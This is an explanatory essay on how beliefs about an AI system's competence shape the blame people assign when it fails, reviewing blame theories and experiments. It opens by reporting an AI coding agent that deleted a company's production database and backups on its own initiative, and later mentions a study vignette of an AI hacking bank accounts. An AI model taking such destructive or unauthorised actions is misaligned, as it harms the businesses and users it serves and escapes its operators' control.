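# How beliefs about an AI's competence change the blame people assign when it fails

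## What blame is and how experiments measure it

Blame is a moral judgment against an agent for a bad outcome or a bad act. For most of a century, psychologists have studied how people blame one another, and in recent years they have used the same methods to study how people blame machines, including self-driving cars, robots, chatbots and software agents. These judgments depend partly on perceived competence, which is how well people believe, rightly or wrongly, that an agent performs a given task. Someone who thinks an AI system is nearly infallible and someone who thinks it is incompetent may blame different parties for the same failure.

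On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it met a mismatch in login credentials and, to fix it, deleted a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. The volume also held the latest backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Farrant (2026) in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*. Railway later recovered the data.

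According to the Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane criticised Anysphere's safety claims and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. Some social media users faulted Crane for allowing the agent too much access. People also blamed the agent, partly because of a "confession" it generated when Crane asked for an explanation. Observers of such a case can blame the AI system itself, the user who directs it, the deployer (the organisation that puts it into service) or the developer (the company that built it). Real cases do not fit these four labels neatly. In this one, Anthropic developed the model, but either Anysphere or PocketOS could count as the deployer, and Railway fits none of the labels.

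Crane's defence included a claim about competence: "We were running the best model the industry sells." This excuses the customer, since a careful buyer could hardly have chosen better, but it may increase the blame on the AI, since the best model on the market should have avoided the mistake. A psychological model of how people get from a bad event to a judgment of blame helps explain why the same belief can have both effects.

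### The path model of blame

Experimenters who study blame for AI often start from the path model, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) set out in *A Theory of Blame*. In this model, an observer notices an event that breaks a norm and then asks whether an agent caused it. If none did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If an agent did cause it, the observer asks whether the agent did so intentionally, and the next step depends on the answer.

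For an intentional act, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Blame is close to zero if the reasons are good, such as self-defence, and at its maximum if they are bad. For an unintentional harm, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity). Capacity includes both the cognitive ability to foresee the event and the physical ability to stop it. The model predicts that observers blame an agent for an unintended harm only if they believe, or silently assume, that the agent had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it.

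In the PocketOS case the agent plainly caused the deletion, but it is harder to say whether it did so intentionally. It issued the delete command on purpose, in a limited sense, but losing customers' bookings was no part of the task. Observers who consider the act intentional will look at the agent's reason, and a credential mismatch is a poor reason to destroy a database. Those who consider it an accident will ask whether the agent should and could have checked first. The same questions apply to Crane, who had an obligation as head of the firm to protect its data. Crane claimed not to have known that the backups shared a volume with the original, and so not to have foreseen their loss.

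Perceived competence affects blame most directly through capacity, because the better people think an agent is at a task, the more they will expect it to have been able to foresee and avoid the trouble. Skill is also one of the five components of the ordinary concept of intentional action, along with desire, belief, intention and awareness, so a harmful result seems less accidental when a skilled agent causes it. Knowledge of a risk can create an obligation to take special care. People often make such judgments before hearing any details, as when they assume that dentists ought to prevent their patients' pain. An AI's reputation could plausibly have a similar effect, leading observers to assume the system could have foreseen a particular harm without considering whether it could. In each case, higher perceived competence should increase the blame for an agent that fails.

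The evidence for the model's order of questions is fairly good. Guglielmo and Malle told participants about a bad event and let them ask questions freely. They asked first about causes, then about intention once they knew an agent was involved, then about reasons once they knew the act was intentional. The pattern held when people had only two seconds to accept or refuse a piece of information. In other experiments, people took longer to revise their blame when new facts moved them from the model's accidental path to its intentional one. These tests came from the laboratory that developed the theory, though, and Malle and colleagues concede that few studies vary obligation, because most invented cases take it for granted. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside test, which turned the model's steps into yes/no questions for mock jurors.

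Older models by Weiner and Shaver, which *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses alongside the path model, also treat blame as the result of assessing causes, control and excuses. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, doubted that this process is so orderly. In his culpable control model, observers weigh whether a person chose the behaviour freely, whether it caused the harm, and whether the person wanted and foresaw that harm. But observers also react emotionally to the person or the outcome early on, and then read the evidence in a way that favours blaming whoever provoked the worst reaction. Alicke calls this blame validation. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, restated it as an automatic judgment for which people revise their criteria afterwards. Malle and colleagues reply that participants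 in their experiments lowered their blame after mitigating news as readily as they raised it after aggravating news. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggests that blame and causal judgment may influence each other.

This dispute affects how to interpret much of the research on AI. Someone who dislikes AI may decide that a system "should have foreseen" a harm because they already blame it. A correlation between perceived competence and blame is therefore weak evidence that the belief caused the blame. Experiments that set participants' beliefs about competence beforehand provide stronger evidence.

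### Judgments that resemble blame

Blame is directed at an agent, whereas wrongness describes an act. Someone may think lying is always wrong and still not blame a friend who lied to spare another person's feelings. Blame also requires reasons. It sounds normal to say "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why," but odd to say "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why."

Causal responsibility is how far an agent's action brought about the outcome, apart from moral fault. Malle and colleagues avoid the word "responsibility" on its own as "hopelessly equivocal", since researchers have used it to mean causation, foreknowledge, intention, obligation and blame itself. They also note that facts about intention and foresight affect ratings of responsibility less than ratings of blame. An experiment that asks who was "responsible" for an AI's error may therefore understate the effect of what people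 believed the AI could foresee.

Trust concerns whether one would rely on the agent again, and people can lose it without blaming the agent, as they do with a broken thermometer. Punishment is a further step after blame, and a person can blame an agent without wanting a penalty or seeing how one could apply. Legal fault follows its own rules. In Alicke's example, the law holds the manager of a food plant responsible for tainted meat even though the manager followed every safety precaution. Conversely, however much a juror blames an AI system, the law has to place the fault on a human or a company because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, an AI system is not a legal person.

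### Competence, autonomy and mind

Beliefs about an AI's competence, autonomy and mind tend to occur together, but they are distinct. Perceived competence is how well people think the AI does its task. Perceived autonomy is how far they believe it chooses its own goals and means. Mind perception is the attribution of mental abilities, which psychologists sort into two dimensions: agency, meaning thinking and planning, and experience, meaning the ability to feel. A pocket calculator is highly competent but has no autonomy, while a robot vacuum cleaner that runs into a water bowl has some autonomy but little competence. Users may see a chatbot as warm and able to feel even when it gets their sums wrong.

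Competence, autonomy and mind matter to different parts of the path model. Competence bears mainly on capacity, and autonomy on whether the AI or somebody else set the harmful course. Mind bears on whether the AI can be a target of blame at all, since Malle and colleagues consider an agent morally eligible for blame only if it can understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. Reports of real failures mix the three. Crane described PocketOS's agent as the best model available and as acting "entirely on its own initiative", so a reader who blames it could be reacting to either description.

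Experiments also have trouble separating competence, autonomy and mind. A self-driving car differs from a human driver in all three, so a study that compares them cannot show which one caused a difference in blame. Participants do seem to distinguish them when they explain their answers. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), in which an AI hacks bank accounts after a user merely asks it to make money, 20% of participants' explanations mentioned autonomy and 6% mentioned capability.

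### How a vignette experiment works

Nearly all of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short invented case and rate blame, while researchers vary one or more details between versions. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) ran a large one with 2,647 people, reported in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* Everyone read about a collision at a busy intersection that injured the driver of another car. Half read that a human taxi driver had hit the car, and half that a self-driving car had. After a first blame rating from 0 to 100, participants learned five more facts, each in a yes or no version: whether the agent intended the crash, wanted it, could foresee it, was capable of preventing it, and tried to prevent it. The two agents and five yes/no facts made 64 versions, each read by about 40 people.

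Readers were randomly assigned to versions, so differences in average blame can be attributed to differences in wording. Most of these differences matched the path model's predictions. Readers blamed the agent less when the crash was unforeseeable, and less again when the agent had tried to prevent it. But agents with low capability drew 4.6 points more blame than agents with high capability, where the model predicts less. One guess is that readers faulted incapable drivers for being on the road at all. The 4.6-point difference is also a poor guide to how a general reputation for competence affects blame, because it pools human drivers with self-driving cars and because readers were told only about the agent's capability in this one crash.

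Another weakness of vignettes is that readers may reject what they are told or infer more than they are told. In the version that drew the most blame (a mean of 91.5), a human driver wanted and intended the crash but could not foresee it, and Stojilović and colleagues suspect that readers dismissed the last detail. Malle and colleagues call participants "inferentially hyperactive" because they search every detail of a sparse story for clues to what the agent knew and intended. People told that an AI is highly competent may therefore not believe it, or may change other beliefs about the AI as well. Careful researchers ask participants afterwards how competent they thought the system was.

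In a between-group comparison, different people read different versions, as with the taxi driver and the self-driving car. In a within-person comparison, the same people judge both things, as when the 50 participants in the bank-hacking study rated the AI and then its user. The choice of design can decide the result. Malle and colleagues describe a study by Nadler in which an agent's bad character raised blame when separate groups read about good and bad agents, but had no effect when the same people read about both. Nadler took this to mean that character affects blame unconsciously and that people correct for it once they notice. Malle and colleagues think that seeing both cases helps people tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. People usually read about one failure at a time in the news, so between-group results are closer to public reactions, while within-person results are closer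 to what people think after comparing cases and reflecting.

### Rating each party or dividing 100 points

When several parties could be at fault, a researcher can ask participants to rate each party's blame separately or to divide 100 points among the parties. The two formats can give opposite answers. The invented figures below show average ratings from one group that read about an AI of limited competence and another that read about a highly competent one. The shares assume that people would divide the points in proportion to their ratings.

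| Party | Rating, limited AI | Rating, competent AI | Share, limited AI | Share, competent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 40 | 60 | 40% | 30% |
| User | 40 | 50 | 40% | 25% |
| Company | 20 | 90 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

Competence raised the AI's blame rating from 40 to 60 but lowered its share of the blame from 40% to 30%, because blame for the company grew faster.

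A similar problem appears in the data of Stojilović and colleagues, who used separate ratings. Once participants had all the facts, they blamed the self-driving car and the human driver about equally, at around 73 points. But they gave the self-driving car's company 68.4 points and the taxi driver's company 34.8. Converting the average ratings for agent, company and victim into shares therefore produces a clear difference, with about 44% of the blame going to the self-driving car and about 57% to the human driver. The problem comes up again in later sections, for instance with a finding on human-like AI as a scapegoat for its maker, which depended on the rating format.

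Experiments can have participants divide a fixed total of blame or rate each party separately, and neither format is the correct one. Nguyen and colleagues had mock jurors split 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI, which suits a court, where the parties divide one sum of damages. Moral blame has no fixed total, and in the bank-hacking study participants gave the AI 78.4 points and the user 45, which adds up to 123. Even so, people seem to treat blame partly as a trade-off. The study's averages, spreads and test result imply a correlation of about −0.4 between the two ratings, so participants who blamed the AI more tended to blame the user less, although the format didn't require it.

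### Reading the effect sizes

Researchers report differences in standard units so that results from scales of different lengths can be compared. The most common unit is *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter. In the study by Stojilović and colleagues, readers' first ratings averaged 64.0 for the self-driving car and 59.8 for the human driver. Dividing the 4.2-point difference by the standard deviation of about 26 gives a *d* of 0.16. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If one reader is drawn at random from each group, a *d* of 0.16 means that the reader from the self-driving group gives the higher rating about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. With the *d* of 1.05 between the two companies, the reader from the higher-rating group does so about 77 times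 in 100.

Within-person studies often report a variant, *d_z*, which divides the average difference by the standard deviation of participants' individual differences. Its values aren't directly comparable with those from the ordinary formula. In the bank-hacking study, the gap between AI and user has a *d_z* of 0.66, while the ordinary formula gives about 1.1 for the same ratings.

Researchers use partial eta squared in experiments that vary several things at once. It is the proportion of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. Values of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14 conventionally count as small, medium and large, and in a plain comparison of two groups they match a *d* of roughly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In the experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, partial eta squared is 0.011 for the effect of capability and 0.033 for the effect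 of trying to prevent the crash. Because the figure depends on what else the researchers varied and adjusted for, it is better for comparing factors within one experiment than for comparing experiments. Statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. A 4.6-point difference is easily significant with 2,647 participants but would not be with 50.

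## Why skilled people are blamed more when they fail

Long before anyone studied blame for AI, psychologists found that people judge failure more harshly when the person who fails is able. In the classic study, *An Attributional Analysis of Achievement Motivation*, Weiner and Kukla (1970) asked 20 male university students to imagine they were grade-school teachers giving feedback on an exam. Participants were told whether each pupil had ability, whether the pupil had made an effort, and how the pupil had done, on five levels from excellent to clear failure. They could give up to five gold stars as a reward, up to five red stars as a punishment, or nothing. Each participant judged all 20 combinations.

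Pupils who had tried received more gold stars and fewer red ones. But able pupils got less reward and more punishment than less able pupils with the same result and effort. Weiner and Kukla attributed this to a common belief that people who fail because they don't use their talents deserve reproach, almost as if wasting an ability were immoral. Ten years later, in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Weiner (1980) gave the example of a bright student who fails through lack of effort.

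Able pupils were treated worse than less able ones even when participants knew that both had tried, so the assumption that an able pupil who fails must have been lazy can't fully explain the effect of ability. Among pupils who had tried, ability mostly reduced the gold stars they received for succeeding, while among those who hadn't, it mostly increased the red stars they received for failing. The harshest treatment therefore went to able pupils who hadn't tried. This makes the result hard to apply to AI, because it isn't clear that people think of software as making an effort.

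The ability effect was also less reliable than the effort effect. It disappeared when Weiner and Kukla repeated the experiment with 18 boys from a high school in a poorer community. It reappeared among 47 female student teachers, whose data imply a partial eta squared of about 0.27 for ability and 0.69 for effort. Both values are large, partly because each participant judged every kind of pupil. When another 41 student teachers rated how much pride or shame they would feel in the pupil's place, shame at failing depended mainly on having ability and less on effort.

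### The darts study

Exam results depend on both skill and effort, and teachers may hand out red stars to motivate a pupil as much as to blame one. Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado (2011) used darts as a simpler test in *Blame the Skilled*, with 52 people acting as judges in an imaginary game show. Participants saw the results of each player's 20 practice throws, in which skilled players had hit the centre 15 times and unskilled players 6 times. Players then competed in teams of two, throwing one dart each, and a team won if at least one dart hit the centre. Participants rated each player from 0 to 10, for blame if the team lost and for credit if it won. They knew that more blame would reduce a player's payout and more credit would increase it. Each participant judged 27 teams, of which 12 lost.

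Skilled players on losing teams received an average of 6.4 points of blame, and unskilled players 5.69. Every player on a losing team had missed the centre, and by design skilled and unskilled players had the same mix of near and wide misses, so only the practice record could account for the gap. Skilled players received 6.13 points of credit for wins and unskilled players 6.05, a difference well within chance.

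The gap in blame is modest, with a *d_z* of 0.4, or an ordinary *d* of about 0.3. How badly the player threw mattered more. A dart in the outer ring drew 6.53 points of blame and one in the middle ring drew 5.55, even though either miss loses the game. Averaged over all the losses, 29 participants blamed the skilled players more, 19 blamed the unskilled players more and 4 blamed them equally. When a skilled and an unskilled teammate both hit the middle ring, exactly half of the participants blamed the skilled one more, and most of the others blamed the two equally.

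The true effect could be larger than the measured one. To balance the design, Gerstenberg and colleagues had both kinds of player hit the centre one time in three in the deciding round, so participants could not use a player's practice record to predict how the player would do in that round. Anyone who noticed this over 27 rounds had reason to stop paying attention to skill.

The darts result fits the path model but conflicts with the taxi experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, where less capable agents were blamed slightly more, perhaps for driving at all. Nobody is at fault for being bad at darts, and the game show chose the teams. If that explains the difference, skill will raise blame mainly where the weaker agent did nothing wrong by taking part. For AI, the effect of skill on blame would then depend largely on whether observers think a less capable system should have been doing the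 job.

### Imagining a better outcome

Gerstenberg and colleagues explain the extra blame by counterfactual thinking, or imagining how events could have gone differently. When a player who usually hits the centre misses, observers can easily picture the dart hitting it. This is harder to picture for a player who hits the centre 6 times in 20. When a better outcome is easy to imagine, the miss looks more like the player's own doing.

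This account also explains why credit did not differ with skill. Earlier research had found that people spontaneously imagine how things could have gone better far more often than how they could have gone worse, so few observers who see an unskilled player hit the centre will picture the miss that would normally have happened. A theory in which people simply react to surprises does not explain the result. On their practice records, an unskilled player hits the centre 30% of the time and a skilled player misses it 25% of the time, so the two events are about equally surprising. Under that theory, the unskilled player's hit should have earned extra credit.

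The darts study did not measure what participants imagined. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* (Gilbert, Tenney and colleagues, 2015) came closer to doing so, though it varied knowledge instead of skill and measured causal responsibility instead of blame. As Gilbert describes the experiments, participants read about Julia, whose faulty lawnmower destroyed her own prize tulips, and rated her as more of a cause if a mechanic had told her that the mower was prone to malfunction. In another story, Josh lent a friend a car and the friend crashed. Participants rated Josh as more of a cause if he knew the brakes were bad, but if he had also warned the friend, his rating fell almost to the level of someone who hadn't known.

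In the last experiment, participants listed four ways the tulips could have survived, then rated Julia's causal role. Those who read that Julia knew about the fault listed more alternatives that she controlled, and these predicted higher causal ratings. Nobody would think Julia wanted to destroy her own flowers, so the result is hard to explain by bad motives. It supports the link from imagined alternatives to causal judgment, though it is still an inference that skill works through the same link.

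Counterfactual potency, a measure from Petrocelli and colleagues that Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) summarise in *If not me, then who?*, gives a rough way to quantify this idea. It multiplies the likelihood that the person could have acted differently by the likelihood that this would have changed the outcome. In the darts game a hit was certain to win, so the second likelihood is 1. If the practice record is used to estimate the first, the potency is 0.75 for the skilled player and 0.30 for the unskilled one. Oddly, the measure implies somewhat less blame for habitual offenders. A driver who always speeds scores low because it's hard to imagine that driver going slowly.

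### Blame as a fall in expectations

A second explanation concerns what a failure reveals about the person. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2014), in *Wins above replacement*, proposed the counterfactual replacement model. The title refers to a baseball statistic that estimates how many more wins a player brings a team than a substitute would. In law, the "reasonable person" test similarly compares what a defendant did with what somebody else would have done. Observers may not blame a doctor whose treatment causes severe side effects, even if a better treatment existed, if they think other doctors would have prescribed the same one.

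In the model, an observer starts with beliefs about what sort of person the agent might be, and so about how well the agent will probably do. The observer sees the act, revises those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and arrives at a new expectation. Responsibility is the difference between the two:

responsibility = expected performance after the act − expected performance before it

A negative result means blame and a positive one means credit. To keep the calculation manageable, Gerstenberg and colleagues allowed only three types of agent. A reasonable agent tends to choose the option with the best odds, an unreasonable agent tends to do the opposite, and a skilled agent can predict the outcome. If someone takes a long shot and fails, the observer rules out skill and leans towards thinking the agent is unreasonable, so expectations drop sharply and blame is high.

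To test the model, the researchers had 83 people judge either goalkeepers facing penalty kicks or game-show contestants guessing where a two-coloured spinner would stop. The odds were the same in both tasks. A goalkeeper might know, for example, that a striker shoots to the right 80% of the time. In both tasks, people blamed agents more for failing after an unlikely choice. Goalkeepers received more credit for a save when they dived to the unlikely side, but contestants received less credit for a correct guess when they chose the unlikely colour. Participants apparently saw an unexpected save as evidence of skill because they thought the goalkeeper might have read the shot, although the instructions ruled this out. They apparently believed that nobody could predict where a spinner would stop.

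Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Lucky or clever?*, then checked the intermediate step by asking participants which type of agent they thought they had seen. Take the goalkeeper who dives to the side with a 20% chance and lets in the goal. On a scale where an unskilled goalkeeper's expected performance is 0, an average one's is 0.63 and a skilled one's is 1, the starting expectation was 0.58. After seeing the goal, participants put the chances at 61% unskilled, 24% average and 15% skilled, which gives:

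0.61 × 0 + 0.24 × 0.63 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.30

The expectation fell by 0.28, and participants gave this goalkeeper an average of 77 points of blame out of 100. The expectation fell by only 0.09 for the goalkeeper who dived to the 80% side and conceded, and he received 32 points.

The 2018 version also added a term called pivotality, for whether the act made any difference. An act scores 1 if it decided the outcome, and ½ if it would have done so only if one other thing had been different. In one experiment, 41 people judged gardeners who chose between a fertiliser with a 30% chance of making a flower grow and one with a 70% chance. A gardener who chose the weaker fertiliser and failed received 74 points of blame if the stronger one would have worked, but 36 if the flower would have died either way. Participants drew nearly the same conclusions about the gardener's ability in both cases, so a fall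 in expectations alone can't explain the difference. Across the goalkeeper, spinner and gardener data, the predictions of the model with both terms had a correlation of 0.86 with average ratings, compared with 0.70 for expectations alone and 0.63 for pivotality alone. The comparison is somewhat biased in the model's favour, because the researchers worked out participants' starting beliefs from their later answers.

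### A worked example with darts players

None of these experiments gave participants an agent's track record, so applying the model to reputations requires a simplification. Here, an agent with *a* past successes and *b* failures has an expected success rate of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and a new attempt adds one entry to the record. This leaves out types of agent, pivotality, effort and the seriousness of the harm. The first two rows below are the darts players, and the last two are agents with the same 90% reputation but records of different lengths.

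| Record | Expected rate | After one more failure | Fall | Rise after one more success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 0.750 | 0.714 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

A miss lowers the skilled darts player's expected rate by 0.036 and the unskilled player's by 0.014, so the simplified model correctly predicts more blame for the skilled player. It also predicts clearly more credit for the unskilled player, because a hit raises that player's expected rate by 0.033 and the skilled player's by only 0.012. In the darts study, however, the two received about the same credit. The full model may explain this, because it allows observers to attribute a success to luck. At the end of the study, participants rated what had influenced individual throws, and they gave chance its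 highest rating for an unskilled player's hit on the centre. Like the contestant who guessed the unlikely colour, that player may have looked lucky rather than better than expected.

The example also assumes that observers judge people against their own record rather than against other people. *Lucky or clever?* illustrates the difference with Michael Jordan, who averaged around 30 points a game. When Jordan scores 18 and the team loses, fans will blame him if they compare him with his usual form but not if they compare him with other players. People who dislike Jordan can pick the standard that makes him look worse, much as Alicke's idea of blame validation would suggest. Observers could likewise compare an AI system with its own reputation, rival systems or a person doing the job. The experiments didn't test which standard people use.

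Wu and Gerstenberg later gave the name "counterfactual replacement model" to a different calculation, in which a person is less responsible for an outcome the more easily someone else could have brought it about in their place. They tested it only on successes, such as villagers building a ship. For failures, it predicts less blame for someone whose replacement would probably have failed too. If every available AI system would have made the same mistake, it therefore predicts less blame for both the user and the system.

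### When a long record should protect

The explanations conflict in the last two rows of the table. In the simplified model, the fall after a failure equals the success rate divided by one more than the number of past attempts. The fall therefore grows with the success rate and shrinks as the record gets longer. It is about nine times as large for an agent with 9 successes in 10 attempts as for one with 90 in 100. The model predicts that observers will blame the agent with 90 successes in 100, whose fall is 0.009, less than the poor darts player, whose fall is 0.014. It predicts the same for any agent with a 90% success rate and a record longer than 62 attempts.

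An explanation based on capacity to prevent the failure suggests the opposite. Both 90% agents could have been expected to succeed, and a better outcome is equally easy to imagine for each, with a potency of 0.9 in the darts calculation. If the record's length matters at all, it should increase the blame on the experienced agent, because a hundred attempts leave less doubt than ten that the agent was able to do the job.

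The darts study can't answer this question because every player had 20 practice throws. An experiment could answer it by holding the success rate constant, varying the number of past attempts, and asking people how much blame they assign for the next failure.

Until someone runs that experiment, there is a case for trusting the capacity account more on blame. The replacement model calculates how much worse an observer expects the agent to do in future, which is close to a measure of lost trust. Patients could keep complete faith in a surgeon with a thousand good operations and still blame the surgeon for leaving a swab inside somebody. Gerstenberg and colleagues say that their model covers achievement, and that moral responsibility would require richer assumptions about character, such as honesty and fairness. However, the model fairly accurately predicted ratings on questions that used the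 word "blame".

If the replacement model is right, an AI system with years of reliable service should receive little blame when it fails, and a new one with a glowing reputation should be blamed most for its first public mistake. If capacity matters more, both will be blamed heavily. It is also unclear what counts as an AI's record. Spectators at a darts match can count the throws, but most people have never watched an AI system do the task it failed at, so their expectations may come from advertising, news reports or a different version of the product.

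## What people believe AI systems can do, and how one failure changes it

People have opinions about how well an AI system would do a task even if they have never watched it try, partly because they have general ideas about which jobs suit machines. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 911 people school maths questions and asked how likely ChatGPT was to have answered each one correctly. Their estimates averaged 80%, compared with 64% among another 222 people who made the same estimate for a randomly chosen person. Expectations are lower for work that seems to need human judgment. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes experiments from 2019, with more than 57,000 participants in all, in which people discounted an algorithm's advice on tasks they considered subjective, even in areas where algorithms often do better than humans.

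Whether people want to use AI is a poor guide to how competent they think it is. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, it found that people tended to favour AI only where it seemed better than a human at the job and the job did not call for personal treatment. They liked its sales forecasts but were reluctant to rely on it for film recommendations or skin cancer diagnoses, though it does both at least as well as people. A patient who insists on a human doctor may therefore still believe that the AI is more accurate, and could judge its mistakes by that standard.

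Companies also tell people what to expect from AI. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, point to marketing that presents it as better than humans at everything. One of their experiments, with 331 people, suggests that such messages can have an effect. Participants who read optimistic rather than pessimistic expert accounts of how intelligent AI would become expected future AI to be more moral, more trustworthy and more dangerous.

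Using a system should correct mistaken beliefs about it, but only if the user notices its errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2026 finding that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident. A chatbot's manner may have less effect on beliefs about its competence. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries, a more human-like design made a chatbot seem more human but did not change beliefs about the abilities that matter for factual accuracy.

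### Why easy mistakes look so bad

Most people see an AI do only a few things and have to guess what else it can do. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 of these guesses. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard AI tests, in subjects from arithmetic to law.

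For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When estimates did change, it was more often after a wrong answer. Vafa and colleagues trained a program on the responses, and it estimated an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that people would learn little from seeing a model answer a basic question about colour correctly, but that a wrong answer to the same question would make them doubt its ability in complex chemistry.

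Dreyfuss and Raux offer an explanation, which they call human projection. When people judge one another at school or at work, they assume that some people are abler than others and some tasks harder than others. Under this assumption, nearly everyone passes an easy test, so passing it reveals little, while failing it is a strong sign of low ability. Success on a hard test is a strong sign of high ability. The assumption works well enough for humans. People then apply it to AI, using their own sense of what is hard:

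perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At 0, people judge the AI by what is difficult for it, and at 1, entirely by what is difficult for humans.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much an observer can learn from a single answer. Suppose the observer thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak AI gets 70% and 20%. Before seeing any answers, the observer gives the AI a 40% chance of getting a hard question right.

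| What the observer sees | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Belief that it is strong | Expected success on the next hard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question right | 95% | 70% | 58% | 43% |
| Hard question right | 60% | 20% | 75% | 50% |
| Hard question wrong | 40% | 80% | 33% | 33% |
| Easy question wrong | 5% | 30% | 14% | 26% |

The easy mistake lowers the AI's expected success by 14 points and the hard mistake by only 7, because a strong AI would almost never make the easy one. This reasoning is sound if strong AIs pass easy questions, but in the maths experiment ChatGPT got about one question in five wrong however hard the questions were for humans, so an easy mistake was no worse a sign of its ability than a hard one.

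Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people reason this way. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw it pass or fail a different problem, and then estimated again. Their confidence fell more when ChatGPT failed an easy problem and rose more when it solved a hard one. The effect was modest. Their results imply that failing one of the easiest problems lowered estimates by about 5 points more than failing one of the hardest, compared with about 11 points when participants judged a human test-taker. Participants expected problems that are hard for humans to be hard for ChatGPT too, but they relied on human difficulty less than when judging a person.

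People showed the same pattern in their expectations before they saw any answers. They thought ChatGPT would get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. Their average estimate of 80% was close to its true score of 82%, but they misjudged where it would fail. The model was GPT-3.5, from August 2023. Current models would answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so anyone who still held the 2023 estimate would underrate them.

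In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers from Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot that sometimes answers the wrong question. Half saw mistakes a person might plausibly make, and the other half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. In their example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat is a reasonable misunderstanding, whereas advice on baby food is bizarre. The fall in participants' belief in Dewey's performance was 80% larger after the strange answers. Of the group that saw them, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the group that saw reasonable mistakes. Few people in either group went on to use Dewey (1.3% and 3.3%), so the evidence about actual use is weak.

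Experience doesn't always correct the error. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants choose between a human and an AI 60 times, and told them each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66% of both easy and hard problems right, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a neutral "black box". Apparently, people who saw the AI beat humans at hard problems concluded that it must also beat them at easy ones.

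Vafa and colleagues found a related problem with more capable models. When people were willing to rely on a model with a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 matched their expectations best. When they required a 99% chance, it matched them worst of the eight models, though by a small margin. An impressive answer can lead people to trust a system with tasks it will fail, and the failure then surprises them.

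The most recent test found less sensitivity to easy mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and the others bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance. On a questionnaire, those who had seen easy mistakes did expect AI to be slightly less useful than the others did. The effect may have been weak because Anthis and colleagues gave participants a summary of the tool's performance, including its error rate. People who know that a tool fails three times in ten have less need to judge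 its ability by the kind of mistakes it makes.

The bids also roughly measure perceived competence in 2026. Under the experiment's rules, a person who is indifferent to risk should bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success they expect.

| Success rate participants saw | Average bid | Implied belief in success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

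The demonstrated success rate fell by 40 points, but the implied belief fell by only 12. Participants in the public sample also expected much less than the tool had delivered, even after watching it succeed nine times in ten, except where it had failed half the time. Some of this may reflect caution about money or doubt about their own instructions, since they had to write the prompts themselves.

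### From intelligence to morality

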